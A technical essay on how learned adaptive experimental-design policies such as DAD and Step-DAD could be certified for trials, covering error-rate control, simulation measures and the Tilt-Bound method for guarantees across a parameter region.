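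The expression is a lower bound whatever critic is used, so a bad critic can only make the policy's score too low on average, though it could still lead training towards poor designs. Ivanova and colleagues offer a second bound without the log(L+1) cap, but it tends to be noisier. iDAD can also use a different architecture for data such as time series, where outcomes are not assumed to be independent given the truth. After the experiment, the critic can help estimate the posterior from the real data. The simulator must still be smooth enough that the computer can calculate how changing the design would change the outcome.

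A choice between two drugs, or among ten fixed doses, doesn't allow such smooth changes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good decisions, is a natural alternative. Blau and colleagues (2022) treat the history as the state of the system, the next design as the action and the information gained as the reward. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how they split the score for a whole experiment into rewards for single steps, so the algorithm can credit a useful question as soon as it is asked. Yuan's dose-finding network was also trained by reinforcement learning, but with a penalty for toxicity. The sponsor can choose the reward, and DAD's use of information is only one option.

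A more recent reinforcement-learning method, ALINE, obtains its rewards from its own inference network, which estimates the posterior. That network trains alone at first so that the rewards are reliable when the policy starts to learn from them. ALINE assigns a probability to each available design and samples the next design from these probabilities, so the same history can lead to different designs. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) uses ALINE as its starting policy but finds that ALINE often performs poorly under strict constraints on the designs. This matters for trials, which normally limit doses and sample sizes.

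### Retraining during the experiment

A DAD network has to be ready for every history that could occur, but a real experiment produces only one, so *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) uses the data from the first part of an experiment to specialise the policy for the rest. The original network chooses the first τ designs. The experiment then pauses while a computer fits the posterior to the real data so far, uses it in place of the prior to simulate possible continuations, and briefly trains the network on them. The updated network chooses the next designs. The cycle can repeat, with diminishing returns.

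| Problem | DAD | Step-DAD | Retrained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden source | 7.04–7.09 | 7.76–7.77 | 6 of 10 steps |
| Temporal discounting | 4.78–4.81 | 6.71–6.72 | 10 of 20 steps |
| Comparing baskets of goods | 10.18–11.48 | 13.88–14.62 | 5 of 10 steps |

Retraining the policy during the experiment gains about 1.9 nats for temporal discounting, with extra training equal to 1% of the original amount. The gains were smaller with two, four and six hidden sources, at 0.70, 0.43 and 0.42 nats. Retraining helped most around or just after the middle of the experiment, when there were enough data to learn from and enough steps left to benefit. It can also reduce total computation. With one hidden source, a network trained with 10,000 initial updates and 2,500 later ones did at least as well as a DAD network trained with 50,000, as long as the retraining came after the third step.

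In the third problem, participants compare two baskets of goods on a sliding scale, and many answers fall at the ends of the scale. DAD did worse there than a step-by-step method, which gained 13.3 nats. Hedman and colleagues explain that the clustered answers make training difficult, so it often settles on a mediocre policy that no small change would improve. Step-DAD largely corrected the problem, but its lead over the step-by-step method is within the margin of error. A sponsor therefore cannot assume that a trained network is close to the best possible policy, and should compare it with simpler methods on the same problem. Results also differ between studies of the same problem, with DAD's lower bound for temporal discounting at 5.02 nats in 2021 and 4.78 in the later paper.

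Each estimate for Step-DAD uses only 16 simulated histories, compared with 2,048 for DAD. Every history needs its own retraining, which makes large simulations slow. Hedman and colleagues obtained significant gains with about a minute of computing during the experiment, but at a minute per run, 100,000 runs of one scenario would take about 69 days on a single machine. Retraining also changes the policy during the experiment, which complicates any certificate.

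### From simulation to real participants

The results for DAD and Step-DAD all come from simulated experiments. For example, the simulator generated the answers to the questions about £100 from a standard model of how people discount delayed rewards. Foster and colleagues suggest online surveys and clinical trials as possible uses.

Adaptive experiments with real people can also work without a learned policy. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron and colleagues ran two adaptive experiments online with 200 participants, using a fast version of the step-by-step method. In the first, a test of ability, participants answered 9.6 of 15 questions on average, and the shorter test kept about 96% of the information in the full one. The paper mentions DAD as an option for harder problems where the step-by-step method is too slow, but moderately complex experiments may not need DAD's speed.

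*JADAI* (2025) trains a design policy together with a network that estimates the posterior, so both are ready before the experiment starts. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) applies DAD's cumulative score to screening experiments, which are used to find the few factors that matter among many. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* uses DAD's approach to train language models to choose experiments.

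DAD is trained entirely inside the simulator, which is important for certification. Training draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates outcomes from the likelihood, and uses the same likelihood to score how informative those outcomes were. Hedman and colleagues describe this as a double reliance on the model, since a wrong model would distort both the training data and the score. The score is also an average over the prior, so a high score doesn't limit the error rate in any particular scenario.

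## What should be measured for a learned policy

Premise 2 requires the simulations to measure the quantities that matter. DAD already supplies each policy's expected information gain, but a high gain is not enough reason to accept a policy, because the policy can still lead people to wrong conclusions, expose them to harm or waste their money.

### Why a high information gain is not enough

Information gain depends on the data an experiment collects, but not on what anyone concludes from them. If the statistician in the small trial raises the 5% rule's threshold to 10%, the data at the first analysis and the information gained by then stay the same. But if both treatments have a 50% response rate, the chance of a false win for the drug rises from 5.8% to 13.2%.

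Information gain also treats all knowledge as equally useful. Caruso and Mozgunov (2024), in *A response-adaptive multi-arm design for continuous endpoints*, object to this in trials that compare several treatments. Their allocation rule gives extra weight to learning about treatments whose average response is close to a target set by clinicians, such as a blood-sugar level that is neither too high nor too low. This changes who receives which treatment but doesn't limit false claims, so they control those separately.

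DAD's basic score has no term for harm or cost. If a dose that makes patients ill is slightly more informative than a safer one, training will steer the policy towards it. A developer can add a penalty, as Yuan did for toxicity, but a penalty only trades harm against other goals and does not limit the amount of harm. Yuan therefore uses the reward only for training and judges the policy by clinical measures, including correct dose selections, false stopping and the number of toxicities.

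Averaging over the prior causes a more serious problem, which would remain even if the developer replaced information gain with the error rate itself. Suppose a policy has a false-positive rate of 1% in conditions that hold 95% of the prior probability, and 30% in the rest. Its average rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

The policy's average false-positive rate is 2.45%, which passes the 2.5% limit, but its largest rate is 30%. Simulating more trials from the prior would estimate the average more precisely but would not reveal the 30% unless someone broke the results down by condition. Passing also depends on specifying the prior more precisely than most experts could defend. If the bad conditions held 5.2% of the prior instead of 5%, the average would be 2.51% and the policy would fail.

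### Worst-case or average control

Whether the 2.45% false-claim rate is acceptable depends on how people use the policy. In 1,000 experiments with no effect to find, run in conditions that vary as the prior describes, about 25 will end in a false claim. About 15 of those will come from the 50 experiments in bad conditions. A regulator who cares only about the total might accept this, but a laboratory that always works in the bad conditions will make a false claim in 30% of its experiments with no effect to find.

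Strong control applies the error limit to every scenario in the certified region, while average control applies it only to the average across scenarios. In the small trial, if every shared response rate from 0 to 100% gets equal weight, the average chance of a false win at the first analysis is 4.1%, but the largest is 5.8%. The first analysis therefore meets a 5% limit under average control but not under strong control.

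The statistician could fix this by lowering the threshold for dropping a treatment from 5% to 4.2%. Seven responses to three would no longer be enough for a win, and the largest error probability would fall to about 4.5%. But if the drug works in 70% of patients and the standard treatment in 30%, the chance of picking the drug at that analysis would also fall, from 61% to 54%. This loss of power is the main argument for average control.

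Caruso and Mozgunov calibrate their designs for both strong and average control of the error rate, using a simulated early cancer trial with four treatments and 100 patients. At the end of the trial, the statistician computes the posterior probability that the apparent best treatment is closer to the target than the runner-up, and claims a winner if this probability exceeds a cut-off. In each no-effect scenario, all four treatments are equally far from the target, and this distance varies between scenarios from zero to ten times the largest standard deviation. For strong control, they find the cut-off that gives a 5% error rate in each scenario and use the highest of these cut-offs. For average control, they choose a single cut-off that makes the mean error rate across scenarios 5%. They argue that strong control can be too strict when a few scenarios need a much higher cut-off than the rest.

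In their simulations, the adaptive designs tend to make the most errors when all four treatments are close to the target. A treatment that does well by chance in its first few patients is assigned most of the later ones, so the others get too few to recover from a bad start. Controlling the average error rate allows more than 5% errors in these scenarios. That may be acceptable if an error only means falsely claiming that one good treatment beats another, but less so if the winner is more expensive or has worse side effects. Another remedy is to assign more patients equally across the arms before adaptation begins. Going from two to five patients per arm sharply reduced the error rate in a case where every treatment was exactly on target.

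The choice of scenarios also affects the average. Caruso and Mozgunov space their distances more closely near zero, so half the points lie in the first quarter of the range. An evenly spaced grid would give the error-prone scenarios less weight, and the adaptive designs could probably pass with a lower cut-off. Finding the largest error rate requires agreement on the range but not on these weights.

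Their main power results use the average cut-offs. In one scenario, a version of their design identified the two best treatments and declared a winner 79% of the time, compared with 88% for equal randomization, but gave the best treatment to 78% of patients instead of 25%. The strong cut-offs are at least as high, so power under them would be the same or lower. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) also suggests that controlling errors can lower power. For two-arm trials, it computes allocation policies that maximise power under a limit on Type I error. When 10% of control patients and 25% of treated patients responded, equal allocation detected the difference in about 25% of simulated trials, compared with 14% and 12% for the two constrained policies.

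Strong control has an additional advantage for a learned policy. Training maximises an average, so it can improve the score by accepting more errors in scenarios that carry little weight. An acceptance test based on the same average would also score such a policy higher, but a limit on the largest error rate would expose the extra errors. Average control is easier to defend when conditions vary between uses with known frequencies, or when a later experiment will check the result, as normally happens after an early cancer trial. Even then, the certificate should include the largest error rate found in the simulations.

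Averages are still useful for choosing between policies that meet the limit. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) describes trial designs that use one function to choose which patients to enrol and another to test the treatment. It assumes that the resulting treatment policy can be deployed only if a test with Type I error control confirms that the new treatment works, so a high average benefit can't compensate for a failed test.

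### Operating characteristics outside medicine

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, group the measures for adaptive allocation under inference, estimation and patient benefit. They observe that researchers report patient benefit less often than the others, even though it is a common reason for adapting the allocation. Laboratories and surveys need equivalents of all these measures. The table suggests one for each, which the developer would estimate separately in every scenario.

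| Clinical measure | Counterpart elsewhere | What to measure in the simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error | False discovery | How often a run claims an effect that does not exist |
| Bias of the estimated effect | Interval coverage | How often the 95% interval contains the true value |
| Power | Shortfall against a benchmark | How much less often the policy succeeds than a simple design |
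| Expected sample size | Cost | Money, time and materials, on average and at the extremes |
| Toxicities | Safety breaches | How often a run crosses a stated limit at least once |

False discovery needs a more careful definition when an experiment tests many hypotheses. If a laboratory screens 1,000 compounds of which ten are active, a test with a 5% error rate will produce about 50 false discoveries and at most ten true ones, so more than 80% of its discoveries will be wrong. The laboratory could limit either the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making at least one false discovery, or the false discovery rate, which is the average share of discoveries that are false. Limiting the false discovery rate is usually less strict, but for a test like this one that rate depends on how many compounds are active, so the simulations would have to vary that number.

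Interval coverage shows again how an average can mislead. An engineer tests ten components, starts with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, and reports a 95% posterior interval that leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side. Averaged over the prior, this interval contains the true failure rate exactly 95% of the time. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the interval never contains it, because even with no failures the interval starts at about 2.3 in 1,000. Anyone who certifies a policy for highly reliable components needs to know the coverage at low failure rates.

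Power is easier to interpret against a benchmark, because some scenarios are so hard that no design succeeds often. The developer can run a simple design, such as evenly spaced measurements, in the same scenarios and limit how much worse the policy may do in any of them. Yuan's network chose the right dose about 3 percentage points less often than the conventional designs. Where possible, the comparison should use the same final analysis for both designs. Yuan notes that established dose-finding designs have their own rules for selecting the final dose, so a difference in results may not come from how the policy allocated patients.

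The time and money each step takes should be measured, because DAD compares policies over a fixed number of steps, and some steps can take more than others. In a search for a hidden source in a lake, a policy that sends the boat from shore to shore might gain more information per measurement than one that samples nearby points, but less per hour.

The right measure of safety is the probability of crossing the limit at any time during the run, because a small risk in each experiment can add up to a large one. If a chemistry robot has a 0.1% chance of overheating in each experiment, the chance that it overheats at least once in 500 independent experiments is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

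### Experiments with no natural null hypothesis

Some experiments have no natural null hypothesis like "the drug has no effect". In DAD's source-location problem every source has a location, and in the temporal-discounting experiment every participant has some discount rate. Rejecting an invented null hypothesis, such as a discount rate of exactly zero, would be uninformative because nobody believed it. For these experiments, the certificate should guarantee a minimum interval coverage and limit the size of the estimation error, rather than limit false discoveries.

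If the experiment leads to a decision, the developer can also count wrong decisions. A team that digs for a buried source could limit the probability of digging more than two metres away from it. When the aim is to choose the best of several options, the developer could limit the probability of choosing one that is worse than the best by more than a stated margin. This may be more useful than using a tie as the null hypothesis, as Caruso and Mozgunov do, because exact ties are rare and choosing either of two equally good options does no harm by itself.

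### Learned policies in simulated dose-finding trials

Researchers have already tested several learned policies in simulated clinical trials. In *Optimal adaptive allocation using deep reinforcement learning in a dose‐response study*, Matsuura, Honda and colleagues (2021) trained networks to allocate patients in a 150-patient trial comparing a placebo and four doses of a drug, up to 8 mg. The trial starts with ten patients on the placebo and ten on each dose. The network then allocates the other 100 in blocks of ten, based on the average response, its spread and the number of patients in each group so far. At the end, MCP-Mod, a standard method, tests whether the response depends on the dose and estimates the dose-response curve.

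Four networks were trained for different goals, each on a million simulated trials. Training used three curve shapes with the same maximum effect. The test used 16 scenarios with 10,000 trials each, including larger and smaller effects, two curve shapes absent from training, and a flat curve with no effect. The networks were compared with equal allocation and with two established methods for optimising the allocation, each in a fixed and an adaptive version.

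All four networks needed a stricter significance level than the usual 2.5% to control Type I error. The table shows these levels and the measures that, averaged over the curve shapes, clearly differed from those under equal allocation.

| Training goal | Adjusted level | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.35% | Power | Choice of curve shape, target dose |
| Choice of curve shape | 2.40% | Choice of curve shape | Power, curve error |
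| Target dose | 2.10% | Target dose | None reported |
| Small error in the curve | 1.65% | Curve error, target dose | Power |

These results directly support taking premise 2 seriously, because three of the four networks improved the measure they were trained on but made another one worse. The power network, for example, moved toward the most powerful allocation in the training scenarios, which gives half of the patients the placebo and the other half the highest dose. Such a trial would be good at detecting that the drug works but would provide no data on the doses in between. The network did not fully reach this allocation, and Matsuura and colleagues attribute the gap to incomplete learning.

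The averages also hide a weakness on one of the unfamiliar curves, an exponential with an effect of only about 0.2 at 6 mg and 1.65 at 8 mg. The network trained to choose the curve shape and the one trained to reduce the curve error both performed poorly on it, although they did well on the other unfamiliar shape. Both tended to assign more patients to 0 and 2 mg, which may have left too few at the dose where the effect appears. When Matsuura and colleagues added the exponential curve to the training, the networks performed well on it and no worse on the others.

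### Adjusting the significance level by simulation

To find the adjusted levels, Matsuura and colleagues simulated the flat scenario and recorded each trial's p-value. They then lowered the significance level until only 2.5% of these trials would succeed. This level is an estimate from 10,000 trials, so the true error rate is about as likely to be above 2.5% as below it. A sponsor who wanted to be fairly sure of staying below could use the 220th smallest p-value instead of the 250th, or simulate more trials. The sponsor should then check the result with a fresh set of simulations, since the original set will show an error rate of 2.5% by construction.

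The researchers' software package, RLoptimal, automates this adjustment. Its code for this step, *adjust significance level*, simulates a single flat scenario with one fixed value for the noise in the patients' responses. It uses 10,000 trials by default and never raises the level above the original one. For yes-or-no outcomes, the scenario has a single response rate, shared by the placebo and every dose. The adjustment therefore controls the error at one point, whereas the FDA's approach would require controlling it across a range of noise levels or response rates. A sponsor could run the code for many points in that range and use the lowest level it returns, which is the idea behind Caruso and Mozgunov's strong control.

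The manual in *Optimal Adaptive Allocation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Matsuura and Makiyama, 2025) recommends training on more curve shapes than the final analysis uses. It also adds a training goal that combines power with a small curve error by rewarding an accurate curve only when the trial detects an effect.

### Related policies and neural-network tests

*Optimal Adaptive Allocation using Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dose-Finding Studies* (Matsuura, 2023) extends the approach to cancer drugs. The corresponding package, described in CRAN's *Optimal Dose Escalation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains a policy to find the highest tolerable dose as often as possible. That goal doesn't include toxicities during the search for that dose, so simulations should count them separately. Yuan proposes to freeze the trained dose-finding network and test it with different numbers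 of doses, other sample sizes and delayed outcomes, but this analysis is still only planned.

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) builds the regulator's test into the training of a network that makes the interim decision in a two-stage trial. The network can stop the trial for futility, continue in one subgroup or continue in both, and it chooses the second-stage sample sizes. The final test controls the family-wise error rate whatever the network decides, so the simulations only have to show how useful the trial is. With one such test, the policy achieved 99.7% of the expected utility of the best possible policy, computed by working backwards from the end of the trial. It also did 10% better than the best trial without an interim analysis.

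In the same study, a developer who optimised for the wrong criterion lost little value when that criterion was only a slightly different test. But for a regulator who simply takes the action with the highest expected benefit, the best single-stage design was to run no trial at all, which had no value under either of the tests with error control.

A neural network can also serve as the final test. The statistician simulates trials with and without an effect, trains a network to tell them apart, and freezes its weights before the real trial. The network reduces the data to a single score. The statistician then simulates more no-effect trials to find a cut-off that the score exceeds only 2.5% of the time. *Finite-Sample Two-Group Composite Hypothesis Testing via Machine Learning* (Zhan and Kang, 2019) applies machine learning to two-group tests of this general kind. If different no-effect scenarios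 need different cut-offs, strong control again requires the highest. Poor training would then reduce the power but not raise the error rate in the simulated scenarios, because the statistician chooses the cut-off after training.

None of these studies reports that a regulator has accepted a confirmatory trial run by a neural policy, though unpublished cases may exist, since sponsors and regulators often keep their discussions confidential. Such a trial would be hard to justify under ICH's draft guideline. In it, ICH advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in confirmatory trials and asks for a "clear and compelling justification" of any adaptive design. ICH also advises against using an adaptive confirmatory trial in place of a proper dose-ranging trial. A dose-ranging trial like the one Matsuura and colleagues simulated is a more plausible place to start, because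 a confirmatory trial would follow it and could reveal a false positive before the drug reached the market.

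## From simulated points to a guarantee over a whole region

Premise 3 requires the measured error rates to hold throughout the certified region. More runs reduce the random error at each simulated scenario, but they leave the points between scenarios untested.

*BOP2-ENR* (2026) gives an example of how much higher an error rate can be at points that were not simulated. It re-examines BOOST, an earlier phase II trial design whose error rate depends on a nuisance parameter. The chance of at least one false claim was 14.8% at the value assumed in planning, but 22.6% when the parameter was 0.7.

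Statisticians often estimate error rates between simulated points by interpolation. *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2025), for instance, approximates the distribution of the quantity that determines the trial's decision across the whole parameter space, which greatly reduces the computation needed for average error rates. Some software instead fits a smooth surface to the simulated error rates. This surface may be accurate, but its margin of error depends on assumptions about the true surface that may be false or impossible to check.

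### Exact calculation for small trials

A trial with two arms and yes-or-no outcomes may not need simulation at all. If s of the n patients in an arm respond, and θ is that arm's response rate, *A computational method for type I error rate control* writes the probability of ending the trial with a given set of counts as

P(counts) = g(counts) × θ₁^s₁ (1 − θ₁)^(n₁ − s₁) × θ₂^s₂ (1 − θ₂)^(n₂ − s₂)

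The factor g adds up the allocation probabilities along every path that leads to those counts, so it depends on the policy but not on the response rates. A computer can calculate g once and reuse it to find the error rate at any response rate without random error. *A burn-in(g) question* (2025) uses such exact calculations to report average and worst-case performance over all response rates.

The calculation is practical for trials with up to 1,000 patients, up from about 100 previously. It would also work for a neural network whose decisions depend only on the counts. If the network makes a new decision for each patient, it could encounter about 4.4 million different sets of counts in a trial of 100 patients and 42 billion in a trial of 1,000. Running it on all of them would be easy for 100 patients but a major computation for 1,000.

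Exact results matter most when the theory behind a test assumes a large trial. *A computational method for type I error rate control* cites an allocation rule that was meant to maximise power but had a Type I error probability as high as 82.2% with 50 participants.

### A bound on the error between points

For larger problems, *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) develops Continuous Simulation Extension (CSE). The sponsor divides the region into small boxes, called tiles, and simulates the trial at one point in each. An inequality called the Tilt-Bound then limits how much higher the error rate could be anywhere else in the tile.

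The bound works because a small change in the true parameter values only slightly changes the probability of most datasets. The total probability of the datasets for which a design makes a false claim therefore cannot change much either, whichever datasets those are.

To make this precise, let X be the complete data and let F(X) be 1 if the design makes a false claim and 0 if it does not. Suppose the error rate at the simulated truth θ₀ is a, and the sponsor wants to limit the error rate f at a nearby truth θ₁. Let r(X) be the probability of the data under θ₁ divided by their probability under θ₀. Weighting each dataset by r converts an average under θ₀ into an average under θ₁:

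f(θ₁) = E₀[F(X) × r(X)]

Here E₀ is an average over data simulated at θ₀. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any q above 1, with k chosen so that 1/k + 1/q = 1, it gives

E₀[F × r] ≤ (E₀[F^k])^(1/k) × (E₀[r^q])^(1/q)

Since F is always 0 or 1, F^k equals F, and the first factor is a^(1/k), or a^(1 − 1/q). The result is the Tilt-Bound:

f(θ₁) ≤ a^(1 − 1/q) × (E₀[r^q])^(1/q)

This holds for every q, so the sponsor can use whichever value gives the lowest bound.

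If X is a single normal observation with standard deviation 1, and θ₁ is a distance v from θ₀, the second factor equals exp((q − 1)v²/2). Write L for log(1/a). The best choice of q is then √(2L)/v, as long as this is at least 1, and the bound becomes

f(θ₁) ≤ exp(−(√L − v/√2)²)

With an error rate of 2% at the simulated point, L is 3.91. At a distance of 0.1, the bound is exp(−(1.978 − 0.071)²), or about 2.6%. The highest error rate that any test could reach there is 2.54%, so the bound is only slightly too high. Yang and colleagues compare the Tilt-Bound with an older bound, Pinsker's inequality, for a test whose true error rate rises from 1.36% to 2.5% over a distance of 0.25. At the far point, the Tilt-Bound gives 2.73%, while Pinsker's inequality gives 13.9%.

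The derivation requires only that the design turn data into a claim or no claim, so the design could be a written rule, a Bayesian model or a trained neural network with fixed weights. The policy can also make random choices, because F can be the probability of a false claim given the data, and the inequality still holds when F lies between 0 and 1. A programming mistake does not invalidate the guarantee as long as the same code runs in the real trial. Yang and colleagues suggest, as a more speculative use, calibrating a trial in which a neural network sets the randomization probabilities or decides when to stop.

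The bound also shows when a grid is too coarse. Suppose a sponsor simulates the first analysis of the small trial only at response rates of 10% and 90%, where the chance of a false win is 2.5%. At a response rate of 50%, the Tilt-Bound from either point is 100%, so the two simulations give no useful limit in the middle of the range. To prove a limit of 6% for all response rates from 10% to 90%, the sponsor would need a little over 300 tiles of equal width on the log-odds scale, even if the error rate at each centre were known exactly. About 100 tiles would be enough for a limit of 6.5%, because it leaves more room above the largest true error rate, which is 5.8%.

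### How the grid grows

More data make a design more sensitive to small differences in the true parameters, so the tiles have to be smaller. With n normal observations, the effective distance between two possible means is √n times the actual distance. Four times as many observations therefore require tiles half as wide.

Additional unknowns require far more simulation. The table assumes that each unknown is the mean of a separate group of observations with standard deviation 1, and that the region is two standard deviations wide in every direction. It also assumes that the error rate is exactly 2% at the centre of every tile, and that the sponsor wants to prove the rate is at most 2.5% everywhere, including the corners.

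| Unknown means | Tiles with 100 observations per group | Tiles with 400 observations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 248 |
| 2 | about 31,000 | about 120,000 |
| 3 | about 10 million | about 78 million |
| 4 | about 3.8 billion | about 60 billion |

The four-parameter case with 100 observations per group would need about 380 trillion simulated trials at 100,000 runs per tile. Yang and colleagues reduce the total by using small tiles and many runs only where the error rate is high.

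The policy's complexity hardly affects the number of runs, because CSE searches the space of possible truths. An exact calculation, by contrast, has to visit every state the trial could reach. A complicated policy can still make each run slower.

### Checking a design or adjusting it

CSE has two versions. One of them, validation, applies to a design that is already fixed. The sponsor computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each simulated point, then applies the Tilt-Bound to that limit instead of to the unknown true rate. The resulting bound accounts for both the random error from simulation and the gaps between simulated points. Whatever the true parameter values in the region are, a 95% bound has at least a 95% chance of being correct at those values, but the chance that all the bounds in the region are correct at once may be lower.

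In calibration, the sponsor adjusts the threshold for claiming success. If the Tilt-Bound shows that an error rate of 2% at a tile's centre guarantees 2.5% throughout the tile, the sponsor can run 9,999 simulations at the centre and set the threshold at the 200th smallest p-value. After repeating this for every tile, the sponsor uses the strictest threshold. Too few simulations or overly large tiles make the threshold stricter. The guarantee still holds, but the trial loses power, which gives sponsors a reason to simulate more.

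The calibration guarantee holds on average over all the thresholds that the random simulations might have produced, so the chosen threshold could have an error rate slightly above 2.5%. The sponsor could strengthen the certificate for a specific policy and threshold by validating them with new simulation runs.

### Two Bayesian trials

Yang and colleagues validated a design modelled on a published Bayesian trial of one treatment in four groups of 35 patients. A statistical model shares information between the groups, so good results in one raise the estimates for the others. The original researchers had calibrated the design to have a low error rate when the treatment works in none of the groups. CSE confirmed that the error rate is low in that case, but its upper bound on the error rate reached 60% elsewhere in the region. One of the peaks in the bound occurs when the treatment works well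 in one group and is just short of working in the other three. The analysis used 7.34 trillion simulated trials and took four hours on a single graphics processor.

They also calibrated a more complicated design, suggested by an FDA official, that compares three treatments with a control in up to 800 patients. The first stage has three interim analyses, at which the trial can drop treatments, stop for futility or select one treatment for the second stage. The second stage has one interim and one final analysis. The unknowns are the response rates in the four arms, and the certified region covers rates from about 27% to 73% in each arm.

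Calibration used 38.6 million tiles and 960 billion simulated trials, and took five days on one graphics processor. The guaranteed limit on the error rate was 2.5%, and the estimated rate at the worst point was about 2.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute about 0.16 percentage points of the difference to random error in the simulations and 0.06 to the Tilt-Bound, which covers the gaps between simulated points.

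The worst point was also hard to guess. It occurred when the control and two treatments had response rates of about 62% and the third treatment had the lowest rate in the region. Poor results in that arm reduce the sharing of information between arms, which makes a false claim for another treatment more likely. A sponsor who simulated only scenarios with four equal arms would have missed the worst point.

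The guarantee holds only inside the region. If the third treatment's response rate falls below 27%, the error rate can rise to about 3.1%. Covering those rates would have required a larger region from the start and more computing.

### Which learned policies could qualify

CSE in its current form needs a bounded region and few unknowns. Yang and colleagues handled four unknowns with trillions of simulations. The outcomes must also follow either a standard regression model, such as logistic regression, or an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and binomial distributions. Yang and colleagues' case studies covered only normal and binomial models. The guarantee applies only to data that follow the chosen model, and premise 4 concerns whether the real data do.

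Adaptive designs need an extra step because the policy affects which data the trial collects. Yang and colleagues treat the trial as if its outcomes came from a table filled in beforehand, with N outcomes for each of K arms, where N is the most patients that any arm could receive. The policy determines which entries the trial reveals. The table's distribution is simple and doesn't depend on the policy, so the Tilt-Bound applies to the table. This approach covers a network that allocates patients among a few arms with yes-or-no outcomes.

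CSE does not directly fit DAD's test problems, because their designs come from a continuous range and no finite table could list the outcomes. A developer could instead restrict the policy to a fixed list of designs. In a temporal-discounting experiment, for example, the policy might choose 20 different questions from a list of 100, with answers that follow a logistic regression with two unknowns. CSE could then cover the experiment, but the bound would treat all 100 answers as data. If the questions are equally informative, the effective distances would be √5 times as large as for 20 answers, and the grid would need about five times as many tiles.

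For continuous designs, the same inequality could work one step at a time. *Deep Adaptive Design* writes the probability of a history as a product over its steps, so r is a product too, and the network drops out because it responds to a given history in the same way under both truths. If the average of r^q for one step is at most M for every permitted design, its average over T steps is at most M^T, and

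f(θ₁) ≤ a^(1 − 1/q) × M^(T/q)

This goes beyond what Yang and colleagues cover, and its usefulness would depend on M. The source-location problem looks difficult because two sources in a plane already have four unknown coordinates. M could also be large, since a measurement very close to a source changes sharply if the source moves a little. The death process is more promising because it has one unknown rate and only four measurements.

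CSE can also guarantee coverage in these experiments by testing every tile and keeping those that the data do not reject. The remaining tiles form a confidence region that contains the true parameter values at least 95% of the time.

Some policies that satisfy the mathematical conditions could be too slow to certify. The four-arm case study simulated about 2.2 million trials per second. DAD's source-location network takes 0.05 seconds per run, so 960 billion runs would take about 1,500 years on an ordinary processor. Graphics processors could shorten this considerably by running many copies at once. The bound also applies to a policy that retrains during the experiment, as in Step-DAD, because the policy is still a function of the data and its random numbers. But at a minute per run, 960 billion runs would take 1.8 million years.

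### Simulating only at the estimated values

In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) show that even in a simple experiment with plenty of data, a statistician can't always avoid the grid by estimating the nuisance parameters from the finished experiment's data and simulating only at those values.

Their example has two arms with the same normal distribution of outcomes. The experiment takes 500 observations from each arm, then the remaining 4,000 from whichever arm has the higher average. To test a hypothesis about the first arm's mean, the computer reruns the experiment many times with that mean set to the hypothesised value and the second arm's mean set to its estimate. It then compares the first arm's observed average with the averages from the reruns. With this approach, the error rate was up to 12 percentage points higher than intended.

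When the arms are equally good, small chance differences decide which one receives the remaining observations. The error in the estimated mean is about as large as those differences, so in the reruns one arm is chosen too often. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the error and the differences at the same rate.

Cho and colleagues fix this by deliberately overestimating the means of the other arms. For an arm with N observations, they add log(log N)/√N to the estimated mean. When N is 500, this adds 0.08, or about 1.8 standard errors in this example. Raising the other arms' means leaves fewer observations for the arm under test, so that arm's average varies more across the reruns and the test becomes stricter. With this correction, the error rate matched the intended level.

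The correction also takes far less computing than simulating every combination of nuisance values. With four arms, 100 possible means for each of the other three and 1,000 runs per combination, testing one hypothesis that way would take a billion simulated experiments, while the corrected method needs 1,000. In other tests, its confidence intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods, with similar coverage.

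Cho and colleagues' proof applies only as experiments become very large, and only to three kinds of policy that tend to favour arms with high averages. A network trained for information gain may allocate observations differently. If a higher mean in one arm led the network to take more observations from the arm under test, the correction could make the test less strict. The proof therefore doesn't justify using the method with an arbitrary learned policy.

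A procedure by Berger and Boos uses the data more safely, and Yang and colleagues recommend it for keeping the region bounded. The statistician could compute a 99.9% confidence region for the nuisance parameters and control the error rate at 2.4% throughout that region. Adding the 0.1% chance that the region excludes their true values brings the total to 2.5%. The guarantee must still cover a whole region, but that region may be much smaller.

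### Fresh scenarios for a tuned policy

Developers often improve a policy by simulating it, finding where it does badly and training it again. Yang and colleagues warn that optimising a design under constraints can move its errors to places nobody is checking. For example, a developer who penalises false claims at six response rates may get a network with low error rates at those six and higher error rates between them. A certificate that relies on the same six rates will miss the higher error rates.

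New random numbers are not enough to correct this. They remove the bias that arises when a developer picks the policy that did best in a particular set of runs, as when *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* chooses the best of 100 candidate first stages by simulation. But the developer is still testing the policy at the same points. Finding errors between those points requires scenarios that played no part in training or tuning, preferably chosen after the developer has frozen the weights. According to a 2021 progress report cited by Yang and colleagues, regulators requested further simulations or scenarios in three of five case studies from the FDA's pilot programme for complex designs.

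The number of fresh scenarios determines how small a problem they are likely to reveal. If a policy fails in 5% of the region, 59 scenarios drawn at random from the region have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in only 0.1% of the region, that chance falls to about 6%. A CSE bound over the whole region would cover even that small part. It would not need fresh scenarios, because it leaves no uncovered gaps where errors could arise, but it would need new runs if the developer had used the old ones to choose the policy.

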